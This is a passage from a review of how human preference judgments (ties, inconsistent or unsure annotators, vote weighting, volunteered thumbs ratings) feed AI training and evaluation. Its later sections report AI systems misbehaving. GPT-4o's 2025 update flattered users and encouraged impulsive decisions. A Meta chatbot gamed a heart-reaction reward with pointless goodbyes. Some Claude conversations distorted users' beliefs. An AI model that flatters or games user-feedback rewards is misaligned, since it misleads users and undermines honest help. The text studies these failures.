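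Dropping ties can make a comparison seem to need fewer judgments than it does. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculated how many judgments a researcher needs for a 90% chance of detecting that one model is better. For a fairly close pair, at the tenth percentile of the differences in the data, the researcher would need 186 judgments if ties were dropped, 300 if they counted as half wins, and 385 if they all counted against one side.

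The middle figure is probably too high, because Lee's formula is meant for judgments with two outcomes, and scores vary less when some are half wins. The reported figures imply that about 21% of judgments on such a pair are ties. Allowing for the smaller variation, a researcher would need about 236 comparisons, 186 of them decisive. Dropping ties therefore does little harm to the test itself, as long as the researcher collects enough comparisons to make up for the ties.

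### Direct preference optimization with ties

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO). It treats an answer's reward as a measure of how much more likely training has made that answer. The gap between a winning answer w and a losing answer l is

d = β × ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β × ln(π(l)/π₀(l))

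Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability under the starting model, and β is a constant that the developer sets. DPO puts this gap into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the model to make the recorded choices more probable. If β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, the gap is ln 4, or 1.39, and the predicted chance of that choice is 80%.

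Standard DPO needs a winner in every pair. Chen, Yang and colleagues created two versions that allow ties by replacing the Bradley-Terry formula with Rao-Kupper's or Davidson's. Both versions widen the gap between the two outputs' implicit rewards when one output is clearly preferred, as standard DPO does, and push the gap towards zero when the outputs are tied.

The researchers tested all three methods on translation from Chinese and French into English, and on summarising online posts. For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two closest in score formed a tied pair. For summaries, they trained a model with standard DPO, then treated the pair with the smallest gap for each post as tied. When they used tied pairs in standard DPO, they treated the slightly better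 answer as the winner.

Adding tied pairs made standard DPO worse on all three tasks. The versions that model ties did about as well with tied pairs as standard DPO did without them, and they stayed closer to the starting model. Developers usually want this, because a model that drifts far from its starting point may lose other abilities. Chen, Yang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why tied pairs limit drift in these versions. If people are equally likely to prefer either answer, the ideal gap is zero, so the two answers should keep the relative probabilities they had at the start.

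The researchers also tested whether the trained models could distinguish clear pairs from tied ones in new Chinese-English data. For the figures below, they set β = 0.1 and classified each pair with the Rao-Kupper formula.

| Training | Clear pairs identified | Tied pairs identified | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
| Standard DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 67.0% |
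| Rao-Kupper version, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% |

A model trained only on clear pairs usually had a strong preference between two translations of nearly equal quality. The gaps between its scores on tied pairs had a standard deviation of 13, and a gap of 5 already means 99% confidence. The Rao-Kupper version reduced the standard deviation to 1.3. Discarding ties did not harm output quality in these experiments, but the resulting model's scores did not show when a difference in quality was small.

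In all of these tests, pairs counted as ties because they were close by an automatic measure or by a model's own scores, not because a person called them tied. This suits both formulas, which assume that ties mark small differences. People might call ties for other reasons, and the benefit could then be smaller.

### What a tie means in arena votes

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, doubt that a draw shows two models are equally good. They studied three sets of Arena votes, on text, web search and images, in which 30% to 40% of comparisons were draws. Rating systems borrowed from chess treat a draw as evidence of equal strength. Under the Elo system, for example, a model 200 points ahead is expected to score 76% against its rival. A draw counts as 50%, so with a common step size of 32, the leader loses about 8 points and the rival gains as many.

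Tang and colleagues applied four rating systems to the votes in order, predicting each result before updating the ratings. Leaving the ratings unchanged after a draw improved the predictions in 11 of 12 combinations of system and dataset, even though the systems still had to predict draws. The gains were small. For example, Elo's accuracy on the search data rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen votes brought no improvement, so the benefit did not come from using fewer votes.

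The researchers then had a language model rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity on a scale from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the models' ratings had little effect, except that draws were 4% to 11% less likely in the tenth of comparisons with the widest gaps. Tang and colleagues conclude that draws reflect the prompt more than the models.

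Lee found the opposite pattern, with more ties between closely matched models. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, the typical tie rate was 11.4%. It was 21.1% among close pairs, in which the stronger model won no more than 60% of decisive votes. Across pairs, the tie rate correlated with the size of the stronger model's lead at −0.575. The sample was small, however. Only 34 pairs in Lee's main analysis of Arena had enough votes, and six of those were close.

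Both findings can hold, because models of different strength can give equally good answers to the same prompt. If a user asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will both say Paris, and the vote will probably be a tie. We can learn almost nothing about the models from that tie. Over many prompts, though, models of similar strength produce equally good answers more often, which would give Lee's pattern.

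Bakshi and colleagues' data suggest that similar answers produce ties beyond what the closeness of the models' scores would explain. Different versions of the same model tied in 44% of votes and different sizes in 43%, compared with 35% for unrelated models. Most of this difference remained when the researchers compared pairs whose scores were equally close. Pairs with more similarly worded answers also tied more often.

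The two studies also covered different ranges of strength gaps between models. Under the Rao-Kupper model with ν = 3, a lead of 87 Elo points lowers the tie rate only from 50% to 48%. If most of the models in Tang and colleagues' data were within 100 points of one another, the draw rate would have barely varied even if ties depended on how closely matched the models were. Lee's typical pair was much less equal, with the stronger model winning 82% of decisive votes.

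The two studies probably also counted different votes as draws. Tang and colleagues' draw rate matches the combined share of "tie" and "both are bad" votes on Arena, while Lee's rate is far lower. A "both are bad" vote depends on the voter's standards and the difficulty of the prompt, so including these votes would weaken any link between the draw rate and how closely matched the models are.

Ignoring draws improves predictions, but this may only show that half wins are a poor way to use draws, which could still contain information about the models. Counting ties as half wins distorts the rating gaps even under Davidson's model, in which ties are most common between equals. TrueSkill, the only tested system with an explicit margin for draws, gained just 0.5% on average from ignoring them, compared with 3.0% for Elo.

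To find out why people call ties, researchers would have to separate the prompt's effect from the models'. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* already estimates a different tie parameter for each prompt. If many pairs of models answered the same prompts, an analyst could check whether closely matched models still tie more often on the same prompt. Several people should also judge the same two answers, with separate buttons for "equally good", "both bad" and "can't tell". If one person's tie reflects equal quality, the others should also call a tie or split evenly between the two answers. If the others mostly agree on a winner, that person probably missed a difference.

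A reward model is trained to score answers, so a tie on an easy prompt is useful evidence that two answers deserve the same score, even when it isn't evidence of which model is stronger. Tang and colleagues' case for ignoring draws therefore applies to leaderboards, and developers who discard tied pairs from training data need a different justification.

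## Unsure annotators and weights for confidence

An annotator who has no opinion about two answers may still pick one, because the task requires a choice or because admitting doubt feels like failing. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. It fills a cell that should be empty, and most combining rules give it the same weight as a firm judgment.

### Answers without opinions

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), by the political scientist Philip Converse, made the problem famous. It used a survey in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin.

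Gradual changes of mind could not easily explain this, because people's answers had moved no further from the originals after four years than after two. Converse proposed a "black and white" model, in which some people have a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random each time. If s is the share with a fixed opinion, the share who take the same side twice is s + (1 − s)/2. This equals 65% when s is 30%. Another 35% of people repeat their answer by chance, so more than half of those who look consistent have no fixed opinion.

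The model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question, which asked whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business. Fewer than a fifth of the electorate seemed to hold a real opinion on it. The fit was looser for other questions, and Converse thought a small third group had changed their minds. He concluded that people with no opinion on an issue "should be set aside" when researchers measure opinion on it.

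Christopher Achen and Robert Erikson reanalyzed the same interviews and instead blamed the questions, because they thought people with stable views could give opposing answers to a vague question. Tom W. Smith reviews their work in *Nonattitudes* (1981). He found good evidence that non-attitudes are common, but no sharp line between them and weak opinions. In one study, a third of people in the Cincinnati area took sides on a law that did not exist. Such answers are not always random. When asked about the obscure Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation, many people guessed from its name that it would curb inflation and answered accordingly.

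Offering "don't know" as an explicit option typically raises the share who choose it by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a 1978 experiment, 4.7% of people said they did not know where they stood between liberal and conservative when the interviewer did not mention that option, and 22.4% when the interviewer did. Not everyone who says "don't know" lacks a view. In a survey on wind energy, interviewers judged that 45% of the "don't know" answers came from people who were torn between the alternatives. Smith adds that people may say "don't know" to protect their privacy, out of shyness or politeness, or to finish sooner.

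A "no opinion" option can lose real opinions as well as remove empty ones. *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) analysed nine experiments in three household surveys. People chose "no opinion" more often when they had less education, when they put in little effort, and when the question came late in the survey. Leaving the option out did not make answers less consistent over time, so Krosnick and colleagues doubted that offering it improves the data. Their interviews took place around 1990, and *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024) argues that the question should be re-examined.

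### Repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should find out whether annotators have preferences before deciding how to combine those preferences. The paper reanalyses PRISM, in which people score chatbot answers, and *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people gave 15,000 ratings of how harmful 150 prompts are, on a scale from 0 to 100.

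Few datasets include two judgments of the same thing by the same person, so the researchers searched for pairs of similar prompts that one person had rated. They measured similarity with software that turns each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores were at least 15 points apart.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
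| Similar pairs rated by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Scores at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Rate for the median annotator | 56.4% | 36.7% |

These figures probably overstate how often people contradicted themselves. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, but the chatbot's answers were also identical in only 65. In the other 71, the person was scoring two different answers and may have been right to score them differently. The appendix also gives a much larger PRISM count at the same similarity threshold, with 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. The median of 56.4% seems to belong with that count.

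The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It comes from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers thought one prompt was clearly more harmful than the other. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" differences came from annotators who correctly gave the more harmful prompt the higher score.

Narrower comparisons give better evidence. In 44 PRISM cases, the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. These scores differed by 35 points on average. One annotator gave 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to an exchange in which a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. Another gave 89 and 15 to the same accurate explanation of whether people may bury a geocache, a container hidden for others to find.

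Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by hand and classed 25 as non-attitudes, because they could see no basis for a preference. They classed 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever they notice first. For example, one person gave ratings of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem either balanced or evasive. In four cases the annotator seemed to have misread the task, and in one the annotator seemed to have a real but unsettled view.

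This sorting is open to dispute. Someone who scores a greeting 10 and then 100 may be sure the greeting is fine but have no idea what score a fine greeting deserves on a 100-point scale. The paper also does not report how many identical repeats received similar scores, so the 44 cases show that large swings happen but not how often.

Three of the PluriHarms pairs made the same request in different words. On these, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points between the two versions, and 16.7% differed by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The average scores for the two versions were 80 and 65, so the wording shifted the group's average as well as adding noise. On a harmless pair about the education of bank executives, only 5% of scores differed by more than 30 points.

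### Do inconsistent annotators judge more leniently?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that random errors do not cancel out, because the more inconsistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points lower on average. Across annotators, inconsistency and average harm rating correlated at −0.65.

Here, though, "inconsistency" has a different meaning. The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this variance by the variance expected from grouping the same person's ratings at random. A ratio near 1 means that the person rated prompts on the same theme no more similarly than randomly chosen prompts.

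Prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a careful judge may have a high ratio. Suppose two people rate five prompts on a harmful theme, in order of severity, and five harmless prompts.

| | Harmful theme | Harmless prompts | Average rating | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 | all 0 | 49 | about 0.01 |
| Lenient judge | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | all 0 | 30 | about 0.7 |

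Neither judge contradicts themselves, and the lenient one draws finer distinctions. The strict judge has a low ratio because the ratings bunch together at the top of the scale. This could explain at least part of the link between inconsistency and leniency.

The researchers also tested how much the choice of annotators affects verdicts. They repeatedly drew five people to rate each prompt and took the majority view on whether its harm exceeded 50. They report that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. According to the appendix, using only the more consistent half of annotators reversed 17 of the 150 verdicts, and using only the less consistent half reversed 11. The 18.6% seems to combine both counts, in which case removing the inconsistent half changed 11.3% of verdicts. Removing a random half might also have reversed some close verdicts, but the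 paper does not test this.

Filtering out annotators turns recorded judgments into missing ones. If the people removed are more lenient than the rest, the judgments are missing not at random, and the remaining verdicts are stricter overall. Li and colleagues found that traits such as education and past experience of toxic content help explain who disagrees about harm, so lenient ratings may reflect real differences between people. Removing them would be an improvement if they were mostly careless. The same traits explained almost none of the differences in the inconsistency ratio, so developers could not use them to screen out inconsistent people in advance.

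### Objections to filtering

One objection that Ghafouri and colleagues answer is that a reward model could simply include a noise level for each annotator. They reply that different failures need different treatment, since an answer from someone with no opinion contains nothing to recover, while one that depends on the wording still gives some information about that person's values.

Errors can still affect a reward model when the dataset is large, despite the objection that they average out. When annotators guess at random, their answers favour neither side, but they shrink the score gaps that the model learns, just as random choices between tied answers do. Reactions to wording may not average out, because many people may share them.

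Inattention could also explain the results, though the researchers reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and answer clear-cut items reliably. They answer the objection that checks cost too much by calculating that repeating 5% of the items in a job of 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each would add $250 to a bill of $5,000. They accept that human feedback may matter less as developers find other ways to train models, and that nobody knows how common these problems are in other datasets.

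They also do not test whether filtering or reweighting annotators would produce a better reward model. Without such a test, the case for repeating some items is stronger than the case for discarding annotators, because repeating items keeps the original judgments and can show where a task is unclear.

### When an abstention carries information

If annotators may decline to answer, their silence can help show which items are difficult. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan, 2026) studies how a program should choose which items to send to people who may not reply. It uses a dataset in which ten annotators sorted 2,999 consumer complaints by product type and could skip any of them. The annotators answered about 75% to 97% of the time.

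The researchers measured each complaint's difficulty by training a classifier and recording how uncertain its prediction was. Annotators left blanks 2.8% of the time on the easiest tenth of complaints and 17.3% of the time on the hardest tenth, about six times as often. Discarding blanks therefore loses a clue that a complaint lies near the border between two categories.

Missing replies can be informative even if they are missing at random. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan assume that, once the text is known, the chance of a reply does not depend on the correct category. But the features that make a text hard to classify also make people skip it, so the pattern of replies helps to locate the borders between categories. In their formula, other things being equal, the information from seeing whether someone replies is proportional to r(1 − r), where r is the chance of a reply. This is 0.25 when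 r is 50%, 0.09 when r is 90%, and zero when a reply is certain.

The researchers then replayed the annotation with the real pattern of answers and abstentions, but gave the program the correct category from the dataset in place of each annotator's answer. This simulates people who sometimes abstain but never make mistakes, which separates the effect of abstentions from the effect of wrong labels.

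After 600 queries on top of an initial 300, the classifier's error rate was 23.1% with the method that learns from silence and 23.2% with one that only allows for the risk of getting no reply. The two methods differ in other ways, so learning from silence may not account for all of this small difference. With only 150 extra queries, asking about the complaints whose classification was most uncertain worked better than either method.

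Each complaint had a correct category, so difficulty was a plausible reason to skip one. A person who skips a question about abortion may find it hard, or may have a firm view and prefer not to share it. The same model could then overestimate the difficulty of a sensitive question.

### Weighting judges by their accuracy

When annotators answer while unsure, the developer must decide how much each answer should count. If a question has a right answer and the developer knows how often each annotator is right, the developer can calculate these weights exactly.

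Suppose that options A and B are equally likely to be right beforehand, the two possible mistakes are equally bad, and each judge i is right with probability p_i, independently of the others. If A is right, the probability of the observed votes is p_i for each judge who chose A, times 1 − p_i for each judge who chose B. If B is right, the two factors swap places. Dividing the first product by the second gives the odds that A is right:

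odds for A = (product of p_i/(1 − p_i) over A's voters) / (product of p_i/(1 − p_i) over B's voters)

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so each vote has the weight

w_i = ln(p_i/(1 − p_i))

and the option with the larger total is more likely to be right. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) attributes the proof that no other rule makes fewer errors to the economists Nitzan and Paroush, who published it in 1982. *Collective decision efficiency and optimal voting mechanisms* (2015) describes the same weights in work by Shapley and Grofman from 1984.

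| How often the judge is right | Weight |
|---|---|
| 40% | −0.41 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

If one judge who is right 90% of the time chooses A and two who are right 60% of the time choose B, A wins by 2.20 to 0.81 under log-odds weighting. The odds for A are 9/(1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1. Six of the weaker judges would have to agree to outvote the stronger one. A judge who tosses a coin has a weight of zero, so a non-attitude counts the same as a blank.

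Weaker judges can still make a group more accurate if their votes have less weight. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) gives an example with five judges, where the two best have a weight of 1/3 each and the other three have 1/9 each. Suppose the best two are right 90% of the time and the rest 60%. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than one of the best judges alone. With the weights, the group is right 92.7% of the time, because the three weaker judges decide only when the two best disagree.

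The solution depends on assumptions that often fail in annotation. If two judges rely on the same misleading source, their errors are not independent, and adding their weights counts the same evidence twice. The developer also has to estimate each judge's accuracy. A judge who gets ten out of ten test items right would receive an infinite weight. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one, as a soft quorum does, reduces the weight to ln 11, or 2.40. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* shows that no single rule is optimal when accuracy is estimated from test results alone, with no prior assumptions about the judges.

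Asking annotators how sure they are makes test items unnecessary, but it requires annotators to know their own accuracy. Someone who claims to be 90% sure but is right 60% of the time would get a weight of 2.20 instead of 0.41, more than five times what it should be.

### The case for abstaining when uninformed

Most elections give every vote the same weight, so less-informed voters can change the weight of their own votes only by abstaining. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995) show in *The Swing Voter's Curse* that abstaining can be their best choice even when voting costs nothing.

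Suppose two people vote on the answer to a question, and a coin flip decides if they disagree. One is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. If both vote, the group is right 75% of the time. If the weaker judge abstains, the group is right 90% of the time. The weaker judge is better than a coin but still lowers the group's accuracy by voting, because the coin then settles disagreements that the better judge should decide. With log-odds weights, no one would need to abstain. As *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) notes, the optimal rule for two judges is to follow the better one.

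The reasoning also applies to large electorates. A single vote can change the result only when the other votes are tied or within one vote of a tie. If other voters are right more often than not, the right option is more likely to be one vote ahead than one vote behind, so a mistaken vote is more likely to affect the result than a correct one. *Aggregating information by voting* extends the argument to voters with every degree of expertise. Everyone in that model leans towards one side, yet many abstain.

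Laboratory elections mostly support this. In *The Swing Voters Curse in the Laboratory*, turnout, margins of victory and the quality of decisions closely followed the theory, although individuals varied. When some votes were certain to go to one option regardless of the evidence, uninformed participants abstained less and tended to vote for the other option. This cancelled part of the bias and left more of the decision to informed voters.

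### Confidence in judgments about values

The argument for abstaining assumes that all voters would want the same result if they knew the facts. McMurray notes that a citizen who abstains trusts the decision to other people, and how sensible that is depends on whether they share the citizen's goals. If they don't, better information will only help them pursue their own goals.

Suppose 60 people prefer that a chatbot give bad news gently and 40 prefer that it be blunt. If half of the first group feel unsure and abstain, bluntness wins by 40 to 30. Weighting votes by the log-odds of each person's confidence could widen that margin, even if everyone votes. If the first group say they are 60% sure and the second group 90% sure, bluntness wins by 88 points to 24. When a question has a right answer and people judge their own accuracy well, greater confidence is evidence about that answer. But here,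 the minority's greater confidence doesn't mean they know better what the other 60 people want.

Many judgments of chatbot answers mix values with facts. Whether medical advice is dangerous is partly factual, so a doctor's view of it deserves more weight than a guess. But the doctor has no special authority on how much risk patients should accept for the sake of comfort. A developer who asks about facts and values separately can weight the factual answers by accuracy and count everyone's value judgments equally.

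Confidence also differs from strength of preference. A person can be certain that they slightly prefer one answer, or care a great deal about a question and still feel torn. Some designers may want strong preferences to count for more, but reported confidence is a poor measure of how strong a preference is.

Confidence may also be a matter of temperament. Surveys on "don't know" answers offer indirect evidence for this. Smith lists shyness and lack of confidence among the reasons people withhold an opinion, and Krosnick and colleagues found that people with less education choose "no opinion" more often. Giving less weight to hesitant answers could therefore reduce the influence of shy or less educated people even when their preferences are as real as anyone's. A developer could limit this effect by comparing each person's confidence only with their own confidence on other items and giving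 everyone the same total weight, so that habitually confident people would gain no extra influence.

### Consistency as a substitute for accuracy

Without right answers, a developer cannot measure annotators' accuracy but can measure whether they give the same answer when they see an item again. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose monitoring annotators this way in *How Humans Help LLMs*, because different people may legitimately prefer different answers, so an expert's opinion is a poor standard. In their model, an annotator either judges an item carefully or picks an answer at random. Converse divided people into two such groups, but this model allows the same person to be careful on one item and careless on the next.

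If an annotator's careful answers never change and they are careful on a share c of occasions, two of their answers to the same item will agree with probability (1 + c²)/2. An annotator who is careful 80% of the time would repeat 82% of their choices, and one who is careful 60% of the time would repeat 68%. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person. With 20 repeats, chance moves the measured rate by about nine points either way, which is usually small enough to distinguish the 80% annotator from someone tossing a coin, but not reliably from the 60% annotator.

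Rewarding consistency can also encourage the wrong habits. An annotator who always picks the longer answer will be consistent every time, and so will one who takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative". Paying annotators for consistency, which Liu, Wang and colleagues consider, would tempt them more to adopt a simple rule.

### How reliable are "slightly better" and "much better"?

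Graded labels let annotators show that a preference is weak without abstaining or calling a tie. Meta used them for Llama 2, a family of language models released in 2023. Annotators chose the better of two answers and then marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". The last grade covered both a negligible difference between the answers and the annotator's own doubt.

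Meta's developers used the grades to set a margin in the reward model's training. With a margin m, the Bradley-Terry formula uses the gap between the two answers' scores minus m:

P(chosen answer wins) = 1/(1 + exp(−(gap − m)))

In one version, the margin m was 1 for the strongest grade of preference, 2/3 and 1/3 for the next two, and 0 for the weakest. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the other, the ordinary formula gives it an 88% chance of being preferred. A margin of 1 lowers that to 73%, so training pushes the two scores further apart. Strong preferences lead to larger gaps between scores, provided that annotators mean the same thing by the grades.

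The study of chatbot memory in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* offers a small test of whether the grades are stable. Ten people repeated their judgments and chose the same side in 51 of 75 cases overall (68%). They did so for 59% of slight preferences and 74% of strong ones, though the difference may be due to chance.

Chance agreement is lower for the 68% than for Converse's 13 in 20, because participants could also answer "about the same", and switching to that answer counted as a failure to repeat. In the main study, 18% of judgments were ties. Someone answering at random with the same share of ties would repeat a given side only 41% of the time. The 59% for slight preferences is 18 points above that rate, and some of the failures may have been small moves from "slightly better" to "about the same". A larger repeat test, with results for every grade and separate counts of ties and reversals,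 would let developers base the margins on evidence instead of setting them by hand.

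## Volunteered judgments: ChatGPT's thumbs and the Moral Machine

Paid annotators usually judge every item that a developer sends them. Chatbot users can choose whether to rate an answer, and most don't. The ratings therefore depend on who chooses to rate as well as on what users think. The Moral Machine, a website where millions of volunteers decided whom a self-driving car should save, has the same problem.

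### Strong feelings and the decision to rate

Researchers studied this problem in online shopping long before chatbots. Hu, Zhang and Pavlou (2009), in *Overcoming the J-shaped Distribution of Product Reviews*, observed that Amazon ratings tend to cluster at five stars, with a smaller peak at one star and few in between. When they asked a group of people to rate the same music CD, most ratings fell in the middle. They argued that the two patterns differ because people buy products they expect to like and because buyers with moderate views are less likely to write a review. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The Polarity of Online Reviews*, examined more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and also concluded that people with extreme experiences review more often.

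Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are delighted, 800 are content and 100 are angry. Each delighted user has a 20% chance of rating it, each content user 1% and each angry user 10%. Delighted and content users who rate it press thumbs-up. The table also shows a new version that delights another 100 users but angers another 50.

| | Delighted | Content | Angry | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
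| Old version: all users | 100 | 800 | 100 | 90% |
| Old version: users who rate | 20 | 8 | 10 | 74% |
| New version: all users | 200 | 650 | 150 | 85% |
| New version: users who rate | 40 | 6.5 | 15 | 76% |

Under the old version, 30 of the 38 ratings come from the 200 users with strong feelings. The new version has 50% more angry users, yet its share of thumbs-up is higher because it turns content users, who rarely rate, into delighted ones, who often do.

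Star ratings can mislead in the same way. If delighted users give five stars, content users four and angry users one, the old version averages 3.74 among raters and 3.80 among all users. The two figures are close only by luck. Under the new version, the average rises to 3.92 among raters but falls to 3.75 among all users.

### How often people rate chatbots, and who does

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and rated at least one turn in 2% of conversations. On Asta, an AI tool that writes research reports for scientists, users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to fewer than 2% of reports, according to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026).

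People rate far more often when they know they are taking part in an evaluation. In *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, a study of chatbots for rheumatology, users rated 2,671 of 6,291 answers, or 42.5%, and liked 92.9% of those. Even at that rate, if we assume nothing about the unrated answers, users may have liked anywhere from 39% to 97% of all answers.

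Frequent users seem to be over-represented among raters. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that daily users were more likely to give thumbs feedback, although the association was weak. Among respondents who had never given feedback through the interface, 35% said they did not know about the option. The survey cannot show what share of all users give feedback, because the researchers recruited some respondents by asking whether they had given any.

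The buttons may also miss some of the most serious complaints. In usability tests described in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily used the thumbs to report unhelpful answers. But when an answer was potentially harmful, some participants at first skipped the thumbs and looked for another way to report it, especially if they thought the buttons only recorded votes.

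The rest of the logs also contain opinions, but with gaps. Nam and colleagues used a language model to detect satisfaction or frustration in what developers typed next, and found a signal in about 8% of turns. Seven-eighths of these signals were negative. Developers often have to write again after a wrong answer but can leave after a right one. The method also cannot assess the third of conversations that ended after one question, some of which may have ended because the first answer worked.

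### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

Several reward signals score the model's answers during training, and the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this signal, together with changes involving more recent data and the model's memory of users, had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

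A calculation shows how an extra signal can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores one point more than a flattering one on the primary signal, and the flattering answer scores three points more on the thumbs signal. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, the honest answer wins 0.8 to 0.6. If the primary signal has 70%, the flattering answer wins 0.9 to 0.7. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

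OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave this more weight than the testers' doubts. Such trials rely partly on thumbs feedback, so they were a poor check on a model that OpenAI had trained to earn thumbs-ups.

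By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the model's previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". It did not say that users who rate responses differ from those who don't, and it published no comparison of the two groups. The episode has at least two possible explanations. Most users may enjoy being flattered, in which case ratings from every user would also have rewarded flattery. Or flattery may delight a minority who rate often and mildly annoy a majority who rarely do, as in the example above. Both may be true, and the published facts do not show how much each contributed.

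In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This would help if users enjoy flattery at first and regret it later. It would not by itself correct for differences in who gives feedback, because users who leave the service are the hardest to ask.

### What thumbs-up and hearts reward

Data from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, support the first explanation, at least among people who rate. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 rated interactions. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

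Users seemed to notice some kinds of harm but not others. The share of thumbs-up was above average in conversations that showed a user had adopted false beliefs. It was well below average when users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The researchers had no ratings of alternative answers to the same messages, so they could not show that the risky content itself led users to approve.

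Trends in volunteered ratings are also hard to interpret. In this study, the share of rated conversations with these risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but users may have changed how they used Claude, or the mix of people who rate may have changed. Sharma and colleagues add that better models make fewer basic errors. If users then report fewer of them, other conversations become a larger share of the ratings even if they are no more common.

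Meta trained a model to predict a single volunteered reaction, the heart that people can add to an answer from the Meta AI chatbot by pressing and holding it (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). About 0.1% of answers receive one. The researchers coded an answer with a heart as 1 and every other answer as 0. The zeros included answers that people disliked, answers they liked without reacting, and answers to people who had never discovered the feature. Answers that contained the word "bye" received hearts twice as often as usual.

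The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot, each giving a different weight to predicted hearts, and randomly assigned users to them.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. Helpfulness, as scored by a separate reward model, fell by 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one.

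Because Meta assigned users at random, the extra hearts must have come from the change in the model, but they do not show that users were more satisfied. An increase of 28% means 1.28 hearts per thousand answers instead of 1, and a model can achieve this by ending more conversations when people tend to react.

Still, people who gave more hearts on their first day of use were more likely to be active a week or two later, even after Han and colleagues adjusted for how much each person had used the chatbot. The researchers suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also scores highly for helpfulness, which should discourage pointless goodbyes.

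### The Moral Machine's volunteers

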